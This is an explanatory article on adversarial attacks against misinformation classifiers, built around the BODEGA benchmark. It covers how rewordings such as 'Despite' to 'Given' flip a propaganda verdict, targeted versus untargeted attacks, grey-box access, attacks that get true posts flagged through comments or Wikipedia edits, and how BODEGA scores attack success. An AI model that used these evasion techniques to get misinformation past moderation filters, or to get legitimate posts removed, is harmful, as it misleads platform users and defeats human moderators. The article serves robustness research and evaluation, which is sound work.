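# What counts as a successful adversarial attack on classifiers of hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours

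## What are credibility classifiers, and what is an attack on one?

A credibility classifier is a machine-learning model that labels a text as credible (0) or non-credible (1). Social media platforms and other sites that host their users' writing use these models to filter out misinformation. An adversarial attack on a credibility classifier is an attempt to make it label a non-credible text as credible by slightly rewording the text without changing the message readers take from it.

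*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) gives the example of a foreign actor who wants to cause panic with the headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" If a platform's classifier blocks it, the actor can try replacing "approaching" with "coming". Both headlines make the same false claim, so a classifier that blocks only one has failed. The paper also introduced BODEGA, a benchmark (a fixed set of data, models and scores) that tests such attacks on four tasks. Several later studies use it.

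TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general in April 2026, describes such filters at work. Automated systems check content before it appears on the platform. Those that handle text search for variations on lists of keywords and use the surrounding words to interpret ambiguous ones, and TikTok has started to use large language models too. When the systems find a possible violation, they remove the post if their confidence is high and otherwise pass it to a human moderator. TikTok applies automatic removal to the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity, and has specialised moderators for misinformation. A classifier that flags a misleading post therefore probably sends it to a moderator more often than it removes it. An attack that stops the classifier from flagging the post keeps it from the moderators, at least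 until users report it or it becomes popular enough to trigger another check.

Other disclosures give less detail. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it is beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its content rules. TikTok says in its *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, that in the second half of 2025 it proactively removed more than 98% of videos violating its "Integrity and Authenticity" policies. That figure can't include violating videos that nobody found, which are what a successful attack would produce.

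### The four tasks

BODEGA treats four problems as the same kind of yes-or-no classification, though the inputs differ a good deal.

- Hyperpartisan news: the input is a whole news article, and the classifier has only the writing to go on, with no outside source to check facts against. An article is non-credible if it comes from an outlet with a strong political bias, whether left-wing or right-wing.
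- Propaganda: the input is a single sentence from a news article. It is non-credible if it contains a propaganda technique, such as flag-waving or an appeal to emotion.
- Fact checking: the input is a one-sentence claim together with evidence from Wikipedia. It is non-credible if the evidence refutes the claim, as a passage on David Bowie's worldwide record sales refutes the claim that he only sold records in Jamaica.
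- Rumours: the input is a Twitter thread, with the first post and the replies joined into one text. The thread is non-credible if it starts from a rumour, meaning information that spreads without a reliable source.

"Non-credible" comes close to meaning "false" only in fact checking. Propaganda can consist of true statements, some rumours turn out to be correct, and the label on a hyperpartisan article describes the outlet that published it. This makes a successful attack harder to define, because the attacker has to preserve whatever made the text non-credible, and that differs from task to task.

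### Two conditions on an adversarial example

Write x for the original text and y for its true label, with y = 1 for non-credible. The classifier under attack, which researchers call the victim, is a function f that returns a verdict f(x). This verdict may or may not agree with y. The attacker turns x into a modified text x*, and x* is an adversarial example if two conditions hold:

1. The verdict changes: f(x*) ≠ f(x).
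2. The true label stays the same: y is still the correct label for x*.

Anyone who can submit texts to the victim can check the first condition. Alone, it is trivial to meet, since an attacker could replace a propaganda sentence with a weather forecast and the verdict would very likely change. The second condition rules this out. If an attacker deletes the word "only" from the claim about Bowie, the evidence no longer refutes the remaining claim, that he sold records in Jamaica. If the victim then no longer classifies the text as "non-credible", it hasn't made an error, because the new verdict fits the new text.

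Checking the second condition properly would require a person to relabel every modified text. Przybyła and colleagues instead assume that the original label still applies if the modified text is very similar to the original. BODEGA's score therefore uses automatic estimates of similarity in place of human labels.

For images, it is fairly safe to assume that a small edit leaves the correct label unchanged. In the work that started this line of research, Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 changed a neural network's decisions by adding specially prepared noise to pictures, which a viewer could barely see. A picture of a bus with a little noise in it is still a picture of a bus. Text can't be edited this subtly, because the smallest possible edit is a whole character, which a reader can see, and the smallest edit to the wording is a whole word, which may carry the entire meaning of the sentence.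 The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) concludes that an attack is pointless if the edit changes the correct output along with the model's output.

This happens in practice. One of the automatically generated attacks in *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in a review. The classifier's label changed from negative to positive, but any reader would also call the edited review positive. People change the meaning too when they write attacks. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked people to fool a sentiment classifier by changing words. They flipped the classifier's label in about half of the cases, but when other people judged the rewritten texts, only 58% of the successful ones still had their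 original sentiment. If people who understand the text change its sentiment that often, there is reason to suspect that programs relying on word similarity do too. These results concern sentiment, which a single adjective can determine, and the risk may be smaller in a long news article.

Przybyła and colleagues illustrate an attack with a sentence from the propaganda task. It begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and asserts that the Trump administration has been nothing but firm with Russia. The sentence uses a propaganda technique, so its true label is 1, which the victim classifier correctly returned with 94.76% certainty. An attack program, BERT-ATTACK, then tested 26 reformulations until it arrived at a version that changes only "Despite" to "Given". The victim labelled this version 0 (no propaganda) with 54.65% certainty.

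The first condition clearly holds, though by a small margin. The two percentages refer to opposite labels, so the score for "propaganda" fell from about 0.95 to about 0.45, just below the usual threshold of 0.5 for such classifiers. A post with a score of 0.45 passes, as would one with 0.05. As for the second condition, the loaded phrase about hysteria remains, so the sentence still seems to be propaganda. But its meaning has changed a little, because "despite" sets the hysteria against the conclusion, while "given" offers it as a reason for the conclusion. Przybyła and colleagues count this as a good-quality adversarial example with a small change in meaning. That seems right as far as the label goes, although a strict reader could fairly deny that the two sentences mean the same.

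### What the attacker can see and change

How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker knows about the victim. With white-box access, the attacker has the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can calculate which parts of the text influence the verdict most. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's output for a given input. Przybyła and colleagues consider both unrealistic for content moderation. Platforms do not usually publish their filters and probably update them often, so white-box access is unrealistic. But developers tend to build on the same few language models, so an attacker can make a good guess at the design and therefore knows more than a pure black-box scenario allows.

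They choose grey-box access. The attacker can submit any text and receives the classifier's verdict and a score for how likely the text is to be non-credible. The attacker also knows the general type of model and has the training and test data, but can't see the model's weights.

Seeing the score helps an attacker considerably. In the "Despite" example, an attacker who saw only verdicts would learn nothing from a rewording that left the verdict at "propaganda". An attacker who sees scores can tell that one failed rewording lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.70 while another had no effect, and can continue from the better one. Przybyła and colleagues concede that real platforms don't provide such scores and reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation, though they thought that regulation such as the EU's Digital Services Act might change that.

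So far the change has been only partial. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first reports that eight large platforms filed under the EU's standardised templates, for the second half of 2025, and found problems of formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight. They also cite an earlier finding that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports, but described actions that were not fully automated in their entries in the EU's database of individual moderation decisions. If outsiders can't establish how much of the moderation is automatic, they are unlikely to see confidence scores. BODEGA's results therefore describe a better-informed attacker than most platforms are likely to face.

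Attacks come in three kinds. Character attacks alter, remove, insert or reorder individual letters, so that a reader hardly notices but the victim classifier no longer recognises an important word. Word-replacement attacks substitute words that are similar in meaning or likely in context, such as "Given" for "Despite". Paraphrase attacks rewrite entire sentences. Of the eight attack methods in BODEGA, six work mainly on words, one (DeepWordBug) works on characters and one (SCPN) paraphrases. SCPN, which produces many paraphrases of a text, is also the only method that does not use the victim's scores.

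### Where BODEGA came from, and which classifiers it attacks

Researchers were already considering adversaries of text classifiers in 2004, in connection with spam. Experiments on misinformation came later. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues made simple changes by hand. In 2020, Le and colleagues left the original text alone and appended adversarial text to it, for example as a comment underneath. The same year, Jin and colleagues ran their word-replacement method, TextFooler, against several classifiers and found the one for fake news much more resistant than those for topic or sentiment. Fake news may have been a harder target, or this particular dataset and model may have been unusually robust. There was no good way to tell because, as Przybyła and colleagues point out, almost every study used its own dataset, classifier and attack.

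BODEGA was an attempt to fix this. It grew out of an EU-funded project at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona that ran from November 2022 to October 2024. *ERINIA* (Przybyła and Saggion, 2023) describes the first version, which had the four tasks and eight attack methods but only two types of victim. The later version has four victims and tests every combination of task, attack method and victim under two definitions of the attacker's goal, for a total of 256 experiments. The organisers of a 2024 shared task (an open competition for research teams) adopted the framework with some additions. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) also includes data for a fifth task, on social media messages about COVID-19.

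The smallest victim is a BiLSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text in both directions, which Przybyła's team trained from scratch for each task. The second is BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of general text, which the team adapted to the tasks. The other two are versions of Gemma, Google's family of open generative models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) uses the same four victims, which makes its results easier to compare with the earlier ones.

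The F-scores below measure the classifiers' accuracy without any attack, on texts kept out of training. An F-score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged texts that are non-credible with the share of non-credible texts that the classifier flags.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Propaganda | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
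| Fact checking | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that called every text non-credible would score about 0.67 on hyperpartisan news, where half of the texts are non-credible, and about 0.45 on propaganda, where 29% are. The BiLSTM's 0.49 on propaganda is only slightly higher. Only fact checking has victim classifiers that are right nearly all the time. On the other three tasks, even the best victim makes many mistakes without being attacked, so some of the verdicts that an attack overturns were already wrong. Larger models don't always score higher. In the figures reported by Przybyła and colleagues, the smaller Gemma model is slightly worse than BERT on propaganda and the larger one is worse on rumours, although they write that the Gemma models beat BERT on all tasks.

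These models are modest by 2026 standards, and the field has partly moved on to systems built around large language models. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys detectors that ask a large language model for a judgement, retrieve evidence for it, or let it browse the web and use other tools. BODEGA doesn't test for the weaknesses particular to these systems, such as planted evidence and instructions hidden in the input, so its results are a better guide to ordinary classifiers built on a pretrained model. Przybyła and colleagues expect, for instance, that attacks that work against their BERT victim will also work against other classifiers built on BERT, since models that share a foundation tend to share its weaknesses.

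## What does the attacker want, and which changed verdicts serve it?

Under the definition above, any change of verdict produces an adversarial example if the true label stays the same. People who spread misinformation want only the changes that get a non-credible text past a classifier that would otherwise have caught it. Whether a change does this depends on the text's true label and the verdict before the attack, which together give four cases.

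| True label | Verdict before the attack | Verdict after the change | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-credible (1) | Non-credible (correct) | Credible (wrong) | Someone spreading misinformation |
| Non-credible (1) | Credible (wrong) | Non-credible (correct) | The platform |
| Credible (0) | Credible (correct) | Non-credible (wrong) | At most someone who wants to silence the author |
| Credible (0) | Non-credible (wrong) | Credible (correct) | The author of a wrongly flagged text |

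Only the case in the top row helps to spread misinformation. If the classifier has already missed a non-credible text, its author has no reason to reword it, because a changed verdict would get the text flagged. An honest author may well want to reword a post that the classifier has wrongly flagged, but this doesn't let any misinformation through.

In two of the four cases the "successful" attack corrects a mistake by the victim, and outside fact checking BODEGA's victims make many mistakes.

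### Untargeted and targeted attacks

In an untargeted attack, success means f(x*) ≠ f(x), so all four cases count. In general, a targeted attack is one that seeks a particular response from the model. Przybyła and colleagues define it more tightly for misinformation. An attack on a text x is targeted if

- the text is non-credible, y = 1, and
- the victim had caught it, f(x) = 1.

A targeted attack succeeds if f(x*) = 0. An untargeted success shows that the classifier is brittle, but it may be of no use to a malicious user, for instance when the classifier had already missed the malicious text before the attack.

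An example from the fact-checking task shows how much the two definitions can differ. The claim is "Sabbir Khan directed a movie", and the evidence is a Wikipedia passage about the release of his second film, *Heropanti*. BERT-ATTACK replaced one comma in the passage with a question mark, and the BiLSTM changed its verdict. This is an excellent demonstration of brittleness, because no reader would think that the question mark affects whether Khan directed a movie. But the evidence supports the claim, so the attack did not get a false claim accepted. If the BiLSTM was right at first, the attack got a true claim flagged as refuted, and if it was wrong at first, the attack corrected it.

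Untargeted attacks are still worth running. A classifier whose verdict depends on a comma is unreliable whichever way the verdict changes, and wrongly flagged posts harm a platform too. Untargeted attacks also don't require the attacker to know any true labels, and they test every victim classifier on the same texts, which makes comparisons cleaner. But the targeted results are the relevant ones for judging whether misinformation can get past a filter.

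### When flagging credible text is the goal

An attacker might want a credible text flagged in order to silence someone else. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) considers an attacker who could be hired either to promote fake news as real or to demote real news as fake, so that a platform removes it. The attacker can't edit the article but can post comments under it, which takes only a user account, and many fake-news detectors read the comments along with the article. The generated comments got five detectors to return the attacker's chosen label about 94% of the time when that label was "real" and 93.5% when it was "fake", so demoting real news was about as easy as promoting fake news, at least against these detectors.

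Whether an outsider could do the same in BODEGA's tasks depends on who controls the input. A news article, or a sentence from one, comes entirely from the publisher, so a rival can't reword it. A rumour thread includes replies, which anyone with an account can add. A fact-checking input includes evidence from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, and Przybyła and colleagues mention vandalism and whole hoax articles as precedents. In the Sabbir Khan example, the question mark was in the evidence, not the claim. Someone who wanted to discredit a true claim could in principle use such an edit, but the platform's system would have to retrieve the passage before another editor corrected it.

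BODEGA's untargeted results are a poor measure of silencing. The attack methods may change any part of the input, including the first post of a thread, which an outsider can't edit. The scores also combine newly flagged credible texts with the three other kinds of change. A proper test would start from credible texts that the classifier had passed, allow edits only to the parts that outsiders control, and count only changes to "non-credible".

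### What other studies count as success

The 2024 shared task ranked its teams on verdict changes in either direction. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the confusion score as 1 whenever the victim predicts a different class than before, and the leaderboard averages BODEGA scores over all attacked texts, five tasks and three victims. The reference results confirm that this is the untargeted measure. For example, the result for BERT-ATTACK against the BiLSTM on rumours is 0.29, which matches BODEGA's untargeted score rather than its targeted score of 0.43.

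Counting only the correct "non-credible" verdicts that an attack overturns, rather than every verdict it changes, would make little difference to the strongest entries. The TextTrojaners team changed all of the BiLSTM's verdicts on rumours, fact checking and hyperpartisan news, including all the correct "non-credible" ones. The distinction could matter for weaker entries. The SINAI team, which finished last, replaced characters with similar-looking ones and changed only 17% of the BiLSTM's verdicts on rumour threads. DeepWordBug, which also edits characters, changed 24% of all verdicts on the same task and classifier, but 91% of the verdicts on rumours that the BiLSTM had caught. The published averages don't show whether SINAI's changes were concentrated in the same way, but if they were, it would have done better in a targeted ranking.

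Later work has not agreed on one definition. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* describes an adversarial example as one that elicits an incorrect response from the victim, but its attack program stops as soon as the response changes, and the BODEGA score counts that change as a success. The two criteria differ whenever the victim's original verdict was wrong. In *CogniDir*, a study of malicious comments written by language models, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) count changes from real to fake and from fake to real, but only where the detector was right before the attack. This excludes accidental corrections but still includes true news that the detector labels as fake after the attack.

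### Fewer texts, and different ones for each victim

The targeted condition removes a large part of the test data. If the attack sets have the same class shares that Przybyła and colleagues report for the data as a whole, about 200 of the 400 news articles, 122 of the 416 propaganda sentences, 208 of the 405 claims and 136 of the 415 rumour threads are non-credible. These are approximate upper limits on the number of texts a targeted attack can use, since it also leaves out every non-credible text that the victim classifier missed.

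The F-scores give a rough lower limit on how many non-credible texts the victim caught. If P is the number of non-credible texts and F is the F-score, the limit is F × P / (2 − F), and the victim caught exactly that many if it raised no false alarms. The limit is about 180 of the 208 refuted claims for BERT on fact checking (F = 0.94) and about 40 of the 122 sentences for the BiLSTM on propaganda (F = 0.49). If the BiLSTM caught close to 40, a single sentence moves its targeted confusion score by about 2.5 percentage points, so small differences in that score mean little.

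Each victim also misses different texts, so each faces a different targeted attack set, which can distort comparisons. Suppose one classifier flags only blatant propaganda, while another also flags subtle cases by a narrow margin. An attacker will probably find the subtle cases easier to overturn, so the second classifier may look less robust even though it catches more. If a classifier flags almost nothing, nearly all the misinformation passes unedited and the attacker has almost nothing to do. A platform would need to know what share of all non-credible texts passes, with or without an attack, and the targeted score doesn't show this.

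### How the scores change

The table gives the best BODEGA score among the eight attack methods, first for untargeted attacks and then for targeted ones. The score combines the rate of changed verdicts with the similarity between the original and modified texts, and a higher score means a more successful attack.

| Victim | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
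| BiLSTM | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.32 → 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.60 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.41 | 0.20 → 0.39 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.30 → 0.41 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.45 → 0.31 | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.58 → 0.52 | 0.21 → 0.44 |

Switching from untargeted to targeted attacks changes the scores most for rumours. Rumour detection is the hardest task to attack in the untargeted setting, as Przybyła and colleagues note. With targeted attacks, the best score nearly doubles against the BiLSTM and BERT and more than doubles against Gemma 7B. The attacks overturn most of the classifiers' correct rumour detections, and the best attack on Gemma 7B overturned practically all of them, so the untargeted results alone make rumour classifiers look fairly safe when they are not. For fact checking, the scores fall instead, and the untargeted results overstate how easily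 a refuted claim gets past a classifier.

Przybyła and colleagues write that targeted attacks are always harder than untargeted ones for hyperpartisan news, "except BERT", and for fact checking. But in their table for hyperpartisan news, the score against BERT also falls, from 0.60 for untargeted attacks to 0.57 for targeted ones, and it rises only against Gemma 2B. They also write that untargeted attacks are always much harder for propaganda and rumours, but the two scores are equal for propaganda with BERT.

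The best untargeted and targeted scores can come from different methods. Against the BiLSTM on rumours, a genetic algorithm that replaces words has the best untargeted score, 0.32. DeepWordBug has the best targeted score, 0.62, but scores only 0.16 untargeted. In the full results from Przybyła and colleagues, the pattern mostly holds for individual methods too. The targeted score is higher in all 32 combinations of method and victim for rumours and in 27 of 32 for propaganda, but lower in 27 of 32 for fact checking.

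The untargeted rate of changed verdicts is an average over all texts, so we can combine it with the targeted rate to estimate the rate for texts outside the targeted set. On fact checking, DeepWordBug changed 53% of BERT's verdicts overall but only 27% of its correct "refuted" verdicts. It must therefore have changed between about 74% and 80% of the others, nearly all of which were supported claims that BERT had rightly passed. On rumours, the same method changed 23% of BERT's verdicts overall and 56% of its verdicts on caught rumours, which leaves between about 7% and 15% for all other threads. DeepWordBug's character edits are much better at getting true claims flagged than at getting false ones passed, but on rumours they mostly do what a spreader of misinformation would want.

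### Does the victim lean towards "credible"?

Przybyła and colleagues don't explain why the direction differs between tasks. Class balance may be the reason, though this is an inference from their data. Non-credible texts make up 29% of the propaganda data, 33% of the rumour data and about half of the data in the other two tasks. A classifier trained mostly on credible examples tends to label a text credible when the signs are weak. To get a flagged text labelled credible, the attacker then only has to weaken whatever made it look suspicious, whereas getting a credible text flagged requires adding something suspicious.

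The class shares fit this, but with only four tasks the match could be a coincidence. Hyperpartisan news is a better test because its classes are balanced and the attacked models still behave differently. Seven of the eight methods do better with targeted attacks against Gemma 2B and worse with them against Gemma 7B. The exception is the paraphrasing method SCPN, which scores zero in both settings. Class balance can't explain the difference between the two models, but it could arise from a lean that varies from model to model.

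SCPN offers a rough measure of such a lean. Its paraphrases of news articles keep almost nothing of the original, so the verdicts on them indicate which verdict the victim gives when the content is gone. The measure is rough because SCPN tries about a dozen paraphrases per text and needs only one to change the verdict. Against Gemma 2B it changed 99% of the correct "non-credible" verdicts and 69% of all verdicts, which suggests a lean towards "credible". Against Gemma 7B the figures are 65% and 73%, which suggests a slight lean the other way. Both results agree with those of the other methods, as do the results for Gemma 7B on rumours, where SCPN changed 98% of the correct "non-credible" verdicts but only 34% of all verdicts.

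Fact checking does not fit this pattern. SCPN changed every correct "refuted" verdict of both Gemma models and about half of all their verdicts, so the models nearly always labelled its badly garbled inputs "supported". By this measure both models lean strongly towards "credible", which should make targeted attacks easier, yet every other method does worse against them when targeted. This is probably because a small edit to the claim or the evidence can break the agreement that a "supported" verdict requires, whereas changing "refuted" to "supported" means hiding a conflict that already exists.

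## How is the success of an attack turned into a number?

Most studies of attacks on text classifiers report either the attack success rate or the accuracy after attack. The attack success rate is the percentage of texts for which the attack finds a successful adversarial example. The accuracy after attack is the classifier's accuracy once all the successful changes have been made. If researchers attack only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, the accuracy after attack is A × (1 − r), where A is the original accuracy and r is the success rate. For example, if a classifier is right on 90% of texts and the attack succeeds on 80% of those, its accuracy falls to 18%.

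Both figures need a rule about how much the attack may change, or replacing every text with an unrelated one could count as a complete success. The usual rule is a fixed limit, known as a perturbation constraint. It may cap the share of words that change or set a minimum similarity between the original and altered texts. Researchers often measure similarity with a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector). They take the cosine of the angle between the two texts' vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. An altered text that fools the classifier counts as a full success even if it is barely within the limit, but as a failure if it is beyond it.

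### How much depends on the limit

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, measured how much the limit matters. They kept the search procedure of TextFooler, one of the word-replacement methods in BODEGA, but tightened its limits. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the whole texts, and added a grammar checker. They based the two thresholds on human ratings of whether the meaning had survived.

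The success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15% on five datasets. In two of them, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to BODEGA's fact-checking task. On those two, the rate fell from about 95% to 7% and 15%. The limit on word similarity mattered most. With only the other two restrictions in place, the success rate was 53–87%.

Limits can also distort comparisons between attack methods. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than an older genetic algorithm because its limits were looser. It required a word similarity of only 0.5, while the genetic algorithm required 0.75. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same limits, the genetic algorithm did slightly better, with 95% against 91% under TextFooler's limits and 12% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

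Przybyła and colleagues object that, for credibility tasks, there is no easy way to choose a limit on changes that guarantees the label still applies. It is unclear, for example, how many words someone can replace in a hyperpartisan article before it is no longer hyperpartisan. The limit also can't be the same for every task. A cap of 10% would allow 50 replacements in a 500-word article, most of which may not matter, and one replacement in a ten-word claim, which may be the word that made the claim false.

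### The BODEGA score

Their solution is to swap the roles of the two conditions. The changed verdict becomes the fixed requirement, and similarity becomes the quantity to grade. This avoids choosing a cut-off for similarity, and the requirement on the verdict needs no arbitrary choice either, because the victim already has a threshold for calling a text non-credible. For an original text x and a modified text x*, the score is

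BODEGA score = confusion score × semantic score × character score

and each of the three factors lies between 0 and 1.

The confusion score is 1 if f(x*) ≠ f(x) and 0 otherwise, so an attack that only brings the victim classifier close to changing its prediction scores 0.

The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model that compares machine-generated sentences, such as translations, with a reference sentence. Its developers trained it to return 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with nothing in common. The training data included artificial examples of contradiction, so BLEURT should detect when a small edit such as a negation reverses the meaning. BODEGA raises the occasional negative value to 0 and lowers any value above 1 to 1. BLEURT works on single sentences, so for longer texts BODEGA splits both versions into sentences, pairs each sentence with the one most like it in spelling, and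 averages the BLEURT values of the pairs. Propaganda inputs need no splitting, and for fact checking BODEGA only separates the evidence from the claim.

The character score uses Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character additions, removals and replacements that turns one text into the other:

character score = 1 − (Levenshtein distance) / (length of the longer text)

Przybyła and colleagues disregard differences in capital letters and spacing, since many attack programs lose these by accident.

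In the propaganda sentence that begins "Despite the hysteria of the left", changing "Despite" to "Given" takes six character edits: removing three of the letters before the "i", replacing the fourth with "G", replacing "t" with "v", and adding "n". The original sentence has 131 characters including spaces and punctuation, and the modified one has 129, so the character score is 1 − 6/131, or about 0.954. The edit changed the victim classifier's verdict, so with an illustrative BLEURT score of 0.80, the BODEGA score is 1 × 0.80 × 0.954, or about 0.76. If the victim had still labelled the sentence as propaganda, the score would be 0.

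### From single texts to an average

The overall result of an attack is the average BODEGA score over all attacked texts, with each failure counted as 0. The published confusion score is the share of all attacked texts whose verdict changed, but the published semantic and character scores are averages over the successes only. The overall BODEGA score therefore equals the confusion score multiplied by the average of semantic × character score among the successes.

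The semantic and character scores published for the 2024 shared task are consistent with averaging over successful attacks only, and not with averaging "over the dataset", which is how Przybyła and colleagues describe it in their overview. The SINAI team changed 17% of the BiLSTM's verdicts on rumours, with a semantic score of 0.85, a character score of 1.00 and a BODEGA score of 0.14. Averaging over successes alone gives a BODEGA score of 0.17 × 0.85 × 1.00, or about 0.14. If failures counted as 0, the semantic average could not exceed 0.17. If they counted as unchanged texts with a similarity of 1, the successes would have to average only about 0.12 to give 0.85 overall, and the BODEGA score would be about 0.02.

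A method that rarely succeeds can therefore have a high semantic score, and two methods' semantic scores usually cover different sets of texts. The table shows results for five of the eight methods in untargeted attacks on hyperpartisan news, averaged over the four victim classifiers.

| Method | Confusion | Semantic | Character | BODEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
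| Genetic | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| BAE | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| SCPN | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

If the methods were ranked only by how often they changed the classifier's verdict, the paraphrasing method SCPN would come second of the eight. Its BODEGA score is 0.00 because it preserves almost nothing of the articles. Even two unrelated texts of the same length would score well above SCPN's character score of 0.02, since many letters would match by chance. SCPN has therefore probably reduced long articles to a sentence or two. The BODEGA score is clearly the right measure here, because the success rate alone would be badly misleading.

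BAE, which uses a language model to replace or insert words, and the genetic algorithm are in the middle of the table with almost the same BODEGA score. But the genetic algorithm changes four verdicts in five, compared with three in five for BAE, and damages the text more. Someone who wants to know how an attack works therefore has to look at the separate factors in the score, which Przybyła and colleagues also publish.

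### The trade between changed verdicts and similarity

Because BODEGA multiplies its factors, an attack that halves the similarity can make up for it by changing twice as many verdicts. Suppose one attack changes 50 of 100 verdicts with a similarity (semantic × character) of 0.90 each time, while another changes all 100 with a similarity of 0.45. Both score 0.45. If success instead required a similarity of at least 0.8, the first attack would have a success rate of 50% and the second 0%. With a minimum of 0.4, the rates would be 50% and 100%. BODEGA avoids this dependence on the limit by giving partial credit to the second attack's texts, but if most of those no longer deserve their original label, they shouldn't count as successes at all.

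Results from Morris and colleagues suggest that this credit can be large. On one set of film reviews, tightening the limits reduced TextFooler's success rate from 86.6% to 10.6%. No similarity factor can exceed 1, so the strict version's BODEGA score would be at most 0.106. The loose version would score higher if its average similarity exceeded about 0.12, which it almost certainly would. Yet the strict version was the only one that human judges agreed, on average, preserved the meaning. A researcher who wanted a high BODEGA score would therefore have good reason to choose the loose limits.

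This also affects BODEGA's own results. BODEGA sets no similarity limit, but Przybyła and colleagues ran nearly all the attack methods with their default settings, and some methods, including TextFooler, have built-in limits. Those limits influence how many verdicts change and how far the altered texts depart from the originals.

Most work on text attacks outside misinformation has kept the figures separate. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) reports the accuracy after the attack, the cosine similarity from a sentence encoder, the percentage of altered words or word pieces, and the number of queries. *PivotAttack* (2026) reports the success rate, the amount of change and the similarity. Separate figures show the trade-off between success and changes to the text, but they often don't show which method is better overall. In one comparison in *PivotAttack*, the new method beats the older LimeAttack on Yelp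 reviews by both measures shown, with 12.9% against 11.1% success and 1.6% against 2.3% of the text altered. On film reviews it succeeds more often (51.5% against 48.8%) but alters more of the text (6.0% against 5.1%), so which method is better depends on how much the reader minds the extra changes.

A third option is to add the qualities up. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) steers its attack with a weighted sum of similarity of meaning, amount of change, grammar, and fluency, which is measured by how improbable the wording is under a language model. In a sum, good grammar and few changes can partly make up for lost meaning, whereas in BODEGA's product a factor near zero brings the whole score close to zero. SCPN's paraphrases might score tolerably in a sum if they were fluent enough. But the BODEGA score does not measure grammar or fluency, and readers may distrust a clumsy text even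 if they understand it.

### Does similarity show that the label still holds?

Similarity of meaning is only a stand-in for the second condition, that the true label remains correct. Morris and colleagues mention a classifier that must decide whether a passage is in modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label. The same could happen with propaganda, since replacing a loaded word with a neutral synonym keeps the facts of the sentence but may remove the technique that made it propaganda.

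The opposite error, in which a text scores well although its meaning has changed, is easier to produce. The headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" has 67 characters. Replacing "approaching" with "coming" takes seven edits and gives a character score of about 0.90. Putting "No" in front of the headline takes three edits, including the space, and gives about 0.96. The character score is therefore higher for the denial than for the rewording. The semantic score corrects this only if BLEURT rates the denial more than about 6% lower than the rewording.

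BLEURT should do that for a plain negation in a single sentence, but averaging over parts makes it harder. In fact checking, if an attack leaves the evidence untouched and BLEURT scores it at 1, the semantic score can't fall below 0.5, even if the claim now means the opposite. If BLEURT scores the altered claim at 0.40, the average is 0.70, about the same as the average for successful word-replacement attacks on this task.

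A single damaged sentence lowers the average score even less in longer texts. If one sentence in a 40-sentence article scores 0.2 and the others score 1, the average is 0.98. This small penalty seems right for hyperpartisan news, because one sentence rarely changes the character of an article. In a thread of ten messages, the same damage to one message gives an average of 0.92, but if that message is the first, the thread may no longer contain the rumour.

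The published semantic scores for rumours are low, even when an attack changes very little text. BAE left 98% of the characters in the threads unchanged but had a semantic score of only 0.42. On fact checking, it left 96% unchanged and scored 0.69. Przybyła and colleagues warn that the irregular language of Twitter messages makes it hard to measure whether an attack has preserved the meaning. Low semantic scores also reduce the BODEGA score, which makes it harder to compare tasks. BERT-ATTACK changed 62% of the verdicts on rumours but has a BODEGA score of only 0.25. If its semantic score were 0.72, as it is on fact checking, the BODEGA score would be about 0.42. Some of the apparent resistance of rumour classifiers may therefore come from the way BLEURT handles tweets.

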